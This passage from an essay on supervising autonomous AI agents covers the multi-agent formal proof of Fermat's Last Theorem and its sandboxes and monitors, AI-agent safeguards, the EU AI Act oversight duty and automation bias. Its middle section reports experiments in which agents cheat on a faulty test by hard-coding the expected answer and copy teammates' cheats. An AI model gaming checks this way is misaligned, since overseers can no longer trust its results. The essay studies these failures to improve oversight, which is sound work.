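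Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of work, and nobody has yet shown that the full set makes developers good at supervising coding agents. Some take little effort, but others don't suit a freelancer, who has nobody to rotate with and is always the person who benefits.

The classifier fits into this programme as one of the routine checks, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ more over whether users will still be able to supervise the agent. Anthropic proposes that users monitor the agent and step in when needed, instead of approving each action. To do that, users must understand what the agent is doing, and Mitchell's group expects them to lose that understanding. In auto mode, Claude Code may hand control back after the classifier blocks three actions in a row. By then the agent is already in difficulty, and the user may not have followed its work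 for an hour.

Requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions would be more practical. In Anthropic's February study, these made up about 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents running on its models. At that rate, a person would review about 80 of every 10,000 actions, perhaps few enough to read properly. But irreversible actions would have to be identified before they happened, and Claude classified the actions in that study, so the system might still depend on a classifier.

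Better limits on access, such as the narrow credentials PocketOS lacked, would reduce this dependence. When Wu's group asked developers what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions are bounded, visible or reversible. Willison responded to auto mode by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

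## Teams of AI agents working for days under one person

A developer who leaves one coding agent in auto mode can still review its work at the end of the afternoon, but nobody could have done the same for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher at Anthropic and dozens of AI agents produced the proof in 11 days in August 2026, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The agents generated about six billion tokens, the chunks of text that language models write in, each roughly three-quarters of a word. One person reading non-stop at 250 words a minute would need 34 years to read them all.

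Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents rewrote a known version of his argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Human proofs skip obvious steps and build on centuries of published work, so mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

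### How the agents divided the work

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team fixed this by moving to a platform called Prove2Me. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the agents, had designed it with colleagues at Columbia University.

On Prove2Me, every theorem that needs a proof is a *card* in a shared graph. If an agent can't prove a card directly, it splits the card into smaller statements and proves that the card follows from them. Other agents then query the graph for cards that are ready to work on, so an agent can find useful work even when it no longer has the project's history in its working memory. Each card's statement and proof have their own files, so dozens of agents can work without overwriting each other, and a plain-language description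 helps them find results to reuse.

Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. The final theorem depended on 29,511 proved theorems.

### What people saw and decided

People did very little of the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that a small team started the run and wrote the one-line statement of the goal, but no other Lean and no mathematics. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents posted written updates, and the team could question them in a chat.

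The agents' forecasts would have been a poor guide to when to check on them. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish Mazur's theorem, a major component. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had estimated at "weeks" took two hours and sixteen minutes.

Peng supervised dozens of agents and saw very few of their actions as they happened. Fan-out hardly limited the project, because the agents could keep working without an answer from Peng. The arrangement was tolerable mainly because the work was reversible. The team could throw away a bad proof and lose only the computing time.

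### What went wrong

Some of the statements were false. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement in one branch of the proof, and the agents corrected it and finished the branch less than three hours later. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to write a proof. That evening, an agent objected to a second lemma that a reviewer had approved, and the reviewer found a mistake in its own reasoning.

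Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, so they don't show how often reviewers missed an error. A missed error could waste days without making the final result wrong. Agents can't prove a false statement in Lean unless Lean is faulty, so the branch would have stayed unfinished until somebody corrected the statement.

### Checking the result in place of watching the work

Lean's core, the *kernel*, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the step or what they intended. A person who trusts the kernel doesn't need to watch the agents to know whether the proof is correct, so this work is unusually well suited to agents running unsupervised.

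Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved at 10 p.m. on August 17, but a final check remained. The platform tests each card separately and takes the smaller statements beneath it as given. When a staff member asked whether the whole theorem was done, one agent recommended the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The team recompiled every card outside the platform the next morning and built the whole proof as a single project the day after. That build fails if the proof contains a gap or relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second program, written separately in another language, also accepted every step. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to put the theorem into Lean, compiled the proof himself and ran a tool that compares its statement with a reference version. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that "it checks out".

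These extra checks matter because Lean can accept a bogus proof. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave an empty result by its logical definition but the whole text when compiled. The company used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The bug was not in the kernel, and listing the proof's axioms reveals the trick, because the list includes an extra axiom that trusts the compiler. Anthropic's final build would have rejected the proof.

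### What the proof checker doesn't test

Lean checks whether a proof proves the statement it is given, but a person still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. If somebody stating Fermat's Last Theorem had accidentally required a and b to be larger than c, then aⁿ + bⁿ would obviously be larger than cⁿ, and Lean would have accepted a correct two-line proof of a worthless theorem. People can check the theorem's statement by eye because it fits on one line, but the full requirements for a hospital's booking system might fill a hundred pages, where a mistake is much easier to miss.

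Lean also doesn't test whether the work is useful for other purposes. In an assessment Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file. Upgrading to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files individually. Several famous theorems appear only in the restricted form this proof needs. Buzzard is continuing his project, which aims to produce something people can read and reuse.

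Side effects are a more serious gap in supervision. Lean checks only the files that the agents submit, so a valid proof would pass even if an agent had deleted someone's data while working on it. Anthropic's accounts of the August run mostly cover how the mathematics was checked, but Martin describes the safeguards for a later run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them.

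Each of those agents ran in its own sandbox without internet access and could reach the shared files and database only through a gateway. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. This is stricter than the permission classifier in Claude Code, which lets edits inside a project through. A separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards. One agent had instructions to split the work among 999 helpers, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through the database. The software running the team sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. Anthropic gave the agents a head start by providing 59 intermediate milestones and 47 results from the first proof.

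Agents can also waste resources on the way to a correct proof. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half the runs stopped or had to restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Buzzard, who received £1 million for five years, wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than that in 11 days. A person can easily cap computing time beforehand, and the cap works without anyone watching.

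### How reliably agents work alone

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so it matters how often agents succeed without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a *50% time horizon*. It records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. The horizon doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone, because a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, and it fails at such tasks half the time.

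According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that AI models can complete had been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

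Existing tests are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of the best models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model chose poor measures of success to focus on.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's summary describes continued rapid growth in some abilities and weaker results where success depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. Similarly, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models real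 tasks from its own work, none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

An agent with a 50% success rate is far more useful if its results can be checked automatically. With a perfect automatic checker, a researcher could let the agent try each task up to five times and keep the first success. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), and the researcher would not have to look at the failures. Without a checker, 50 of every 100 results are wrong or incomplete, and somebody has to find out which. If each task would take three hours by hand and each result took an hour to check, the researcher would spend 100 hours checking to save 150 hours of work on the 50 tasks the agent got right.

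### How cheating spreads in a team

A faulty automatic check can make matters worse. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

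Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

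Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may come from the problems, since an agent is more likely to see a cheat on a problem that is easy to cheat on. Vaid therefore also tested agents on planted records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. A single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

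Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the record no longer labelled anything as accepted. Cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

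The experiments left agents no honest way to pass, which is unusual in ordinary work. But agents in the Fermat project faced a similar problem whenever a statement was false, because no honest proof could succeed. Lean wouldn't accept a dishonest proof either, so the agents had to correct the statement.

### Using agents to check agents

In one of Vaid's experiments, an agent acted as the reviewer and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", went on to cheat.

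Vaid's conclusion that rejecting a cheat offers little protection seems too pessimistic if the reviewer also reads the copies. At the same error rate, the reviewer would probably catch all 59. The team would waste effort, but little bad work would get through. The greater danger is the rare cheat that the reviewer accepts, because nearly every agent that sees it may copy it. Agents running the same model may also miss the same things, much as three Waymo cars drove into the same road closure.

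Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents can't write code to fit them. Warnings from honest agents work better before the record accepts a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted. Starting each new problem with a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation, while new agents that took over with written notes cheated 39% of the time. Agents that had started with an empty record cheated 32% of the time.

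The choice of model may matter more than any of this. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's tests and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Among OpenAI's models, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but gpt-5.6-terra's only from 17% to 58%. But the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

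Cheating rates in everyday work could be quite different from those in an experiment, but even a low rate matters in a large team. If each agent cheats on 1% of tasks, and 50 agents each do one task independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. One accepted cheat may lead to others, so a large team needs a good check on its results. Closer monitoring may not make up for a weak check, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

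One person can still learn a lot about a team's work by reading a random sample of what the system accepted. If 5% of the accepted pieces are cheats, someone who reads 60 pieces has a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), whether the team has produced a thousand pieces or a million. This works only if the reader can recognise a cheat. The sample has to come from accepted work because other agents are most likely to copy the cheats that were accepted.

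## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. This goes further than reviewing a sample of what AI agents did overnight, which can find mistakes only after the agents have made them.

### Which systems are high-risk

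An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, may intend it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing.

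Much of what robots and agents do falls outside Article 14. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars to their own approval rules. Amendments in 2026 did much the same for machinery, so the duty won't apply directly to delivery robots. The Machinery Regulation requires a supervisory function for them instead. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database.

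A provider can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's purpose, which a reviewer doesn't change. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never for a system that profiles people. Under the draft, agents count as a single system if their linked actions serve one high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the label by having one agent read job applications and another rank them.

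General-purpose agents are harder to classify. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that markets an agent as suitable for almost anything can't avoid the oversight duty just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. An employer that uses an ordinary office agent to judge job applicants may itself take on a provider's obligations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

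### What the provider builds and the deployer does

The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. It can also do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

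- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider must help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which is easier than helping them resist it. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

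*Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

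Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though they don't have to watch the camera live. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove much of the rule's protection.

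### The delay and the missing standards

The duty was due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days before that date, postponed it to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, the duty applies from August 2, 2028.

The Act covers high-risk systems that went on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but a private employer could buy a hiring agent in November 2027 and perhaps never have to meet the oversight duty. Agents often get a new underlying model every few months, and the amended article doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change.

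Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so the standard will largely determine what Article 14 means in practice.

A draft now exists, and its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers and "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last of these evidently covers systems that act too quickly for anyone to stop them. The German public consultation on the draft closed on October 7, 2026, according to DIN.

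The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the consultation on a delayed AI standard has a positive outcome, they will skip the usual formal vote and address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a flaw raised during the consultation could remain in the first version companies use. On November 27, 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

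The Commission still plans separate guidelines on meeting the high-risk requirements. Until it publishes them, companies can use a practical guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

### An agent that screens applicants overnight

Suppose a retailer receives 600 applications for a store manager's job. At 10 p.m. its software agent starts reading them. It looks up past employers online, scores each applicant, and prepares 30 interview invitations and 570 rejections. It finishes at 4 a.m., and a recruiter arrives at 8.

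The agent is high-risk because the employment category includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026). It can be high-risk even if the recruiter makes the final decision, as Angene points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). Scoring people on their likely performance at work is also profiling, so the exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply.

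| Duty | Can the retailer meet it with nobody watching at night? |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the agent | Mostly, if alerts reach someone and the recruiter can follow the logs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes, because the risk arises when the recruiter reads the scores |
| Interpret the output | Yes, if each score comes with evidence the recruiter can check |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Yes, if the emails wait as drafts, but only partly once the agent has sent them |
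| Intervene or stop the agent | Unclear, unless someone is on call |
| Assign trained overseers, keep logs and inform applicants | Yes |

The retailer's most useful decision is to hold the emails. Safin and Balta call this arrangement *write staging*, in which an agent's changes wait until a person releases them. A mistake the agent makes at 2 a.m. therefore does not harm an applicant before 8 a.m.

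The recruiter still needs time to find it. Two hours for 600 applications is 12 seconds each. If she reads only the 30 on the shortlist, she may spot an unsuitable candidate, but she will not find a good one the agent rejected. She could spend 100 minutes reading 50 of the rejected applications. If 4% of the agent's rejections were wrong, she would have nearly a nine in ten chance of finding at least one wrongly rejected candidate, and would then know not to release the rest of the rejections.

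The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits this arrangement. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing, and gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If the agent sent the rejections itself, the retailer would need an exception, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and would usually still have to let applicants ask for a human review. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a recruiter release all 570 rejections with one click might therefore not satisfy the GDPR either.

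### Where the wording doesn't fit agents

Article 14 works best for a system that produces one result for a person to judge, such as a credit score. If the retailer's agent takes 40 steps per applicant, it takes 24,000 steps in a night. It isn't clear whether the "output" that the recruiter must be able to interpret and override is the final score or the result of every step. If the agent looks up another person with the applicant's name, the score may look normal, and the recruiter can correct it only if she can see which page the agent used.

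The article also requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". On a strict reading, somebody must be available even at 2 a.m. On a looser reading, the provider only has to make oversight possible, and the deployer can decide when to use it. The looser reading seems better supported, because the article concerns system design and lets the measures vary with the risk. But oversight must also be effective, and a review at 8 a.m. is not effective against rejections sent at 3 a.m.

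The duty to halt in a safe state raises a similar problem. If someone stops the agent after it has sent 200 of its 570 rejections, the software is idle, but 370 applicants haven't been told they were rejected. A helper agent may also keep running after the main one stops. The 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies, but only in an annex of codes for the bodies that certify systems, and the listing doesn't resolve either problem.

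Regulators will also have trouble testing compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but would need to run an experiment to find out whether recruiters notice bad scores.

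### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that laws like the EU AI Act rest on a mistaken view of what human overseers can do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found two problems.

First, people often can't perform the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice from software, and they often make decisions worse when they depart from its advice. Training, explanations and warnings have not reliably fixed this.

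The second problem follows from the first, because lawmakers who assume that oversight works will permit systems they might otherwise reject. An agency can buy a flawed tool and tell critics that an official has the final word. When the tool causes harm, the official takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green proposed *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move the main check from the official handling a single case to the institution deciding whether to use the algorithm.

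### Do overseers correct errors or add them?

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion and saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

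The last two columns below apply the radiologists' accuracy to those 40 X-rays. A radiologist corrects an error by choosing the right category after a wrong suggestion, and adds one by choosing a wrong category after a right suggestion.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
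| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The less experienced radiologists made the results worse than the suggestions alone, and the experts made them very slightly better. With a more accurate machine, even the experts might make the results worse. If only two of the 40 suggestions were wrong and the experts' accuracy stayed the same, they would correct about one error and add nearly seven. Some of the added errors are probably ordinary disagreement, though, because radiologists often differ over these categories even without AI.

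An experiment on hiring is closer to the retailer's case. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, across 1,526 scenarios. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When a simulated AI favoured candidates of a particular race, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They therefore did little to protect applicants from a strongly biased system, although they were not professional recruiters filling real jobs.

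### The replies to Green

Overseers sometimes catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk in each report of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

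These workers had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. A recruiter who sees only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with. The two experiments and the Allegheny case are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that independent information matters more than a general warning about automation bias. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues drew up a similar list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. A designer can influence at least the first two.

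Another reply is that the Act doesn't rely on overseers alone. It also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. This makes it better than many of the policies Green criticised. But the provider of a hiring system normally assesses its own compliance, with no outside certifier, so nothing like Green's public review takes place before the system goes on sale. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it, but an ordinary private employer doesn't have to.

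People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. A rejected applicant can ask a recruiter to explain the decision and dispute the answer. This benefit depends on the recruiter having judged the application, rather than approved a batch of automated decisions.

Green designed his alternative for governments, and a public vote on every company's hiring software would be impractical. Democratic bodies can also approve bad systems. His demand for evidence is easier to apply to companies, since a provider could test recruiters with planted errors, as Anthropic did in its coding experiment, and publish how many they caught. The draft European standard includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which might lead to such tests. Without them, his objection applies to Article 14 too, because a provider could build every required control for overseers who rarely notice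 when to use them.

### Singapore's intervention points

Singapore has taken a different approach to agents, focusing on which actions need human involvement. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, was published in July. Its companion report on agents accepts that approving every action becomes impossible as agents do more and work faster. It proposes that organisations decide where people should intervene based on an action's risk and whether it can be reversed.

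Human oversight is one of ten principles in the companion report. The others include giving an agent no more access than it needs, making its actions traceable to an identity, and being able to interrupt it. The Consensus also warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify that oversight.

Singapore's government published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make named people accountable, apply technical controls, and tell users what they are responsible for. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an agent makes a payment or deletes data, and regular audits to check whether the people giving approval are still effective.

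This approach gives the retailer a clearer answer than Article 14 does. The agent can read and score applications without approval, but a person must approve a rejection before the agent sends it. This fits Anthropic's argument against making people approve every action, and still requires approval where a mistake would be hard to undo.

However, reversibility can be a misleading guide. A rule based on it might not require anyone to look at a low score in a spreadsheet, because the score is easy to change. If nobody looks, the applicant loses the job just as if the agent had sent the rejection itself. The retailer would also need a rule that someone reads a sample of the low scores.

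A company could use Singapore's documents to decide where to put people and Article 14 to determine what those people must be able to do. It can ignore Singapore's advice without penalty, but if it breaches the EU duty, it could eventually be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### The case for not building fully autonomous agents

None of these rules bans an agent merely for being highly autonomous. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, two of the critics of routine approval, went further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), written with Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli. The paper defines a "fully autonomous" agent, roughly, as one that can write and run its own code without limits that people have set in advance.

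Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. A chatbot that invents a fact misleads its reader, but an agent can act on the invented fact, and its next steps may build on the mistake. An agent with access to more of a user's accounts can also expose more private information. They favour semi-autonomous agents, which they think can offer many of the benefits while people keep some control.

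In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews prepared for take-off, but staff checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. A fully automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

Critics of a ban can object that autonomy is only part of the risk. Safin and Balta's legislation monitor is highly autonomous, yet it can't alter an official record. An agent that asks permission before each bank transfer is less autonomous but could do far more damage if its user approves the requests without reading them. The agents that reproduced the Fermat proof without a researcher steering them wrote and ran a great deal of code, but in sandboxes without internet access. If such limits take an agent outside the definition, the proposal would prohibit much less than its title suggests.

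Keeping a person involved may also achieve little. Mitchell and Ghosh argued a year later that supervising agents wears down the supervisor's skills. This weakens the case for semi-autonomy unless employers provide the support the pair recommend. They would presumably answer that poor human control is a reason to improve that control and to build less autonomous agents in the meantime.

A ban on developing these agents would also be hard to enforce. If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng's group argues, the same model can power an agent that asks before each step and one that never asks, so an inspector couldn't tell from the model which agent a customer will run. A rule about use would be easier to apply, such as one that prohibits an agent from taking irreversible actions without a limit or approval step that it can't remove. The 1980 false alarm strongly supports such a rule, but it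 gives much less reason to ban an unsupervised agent that can only read.
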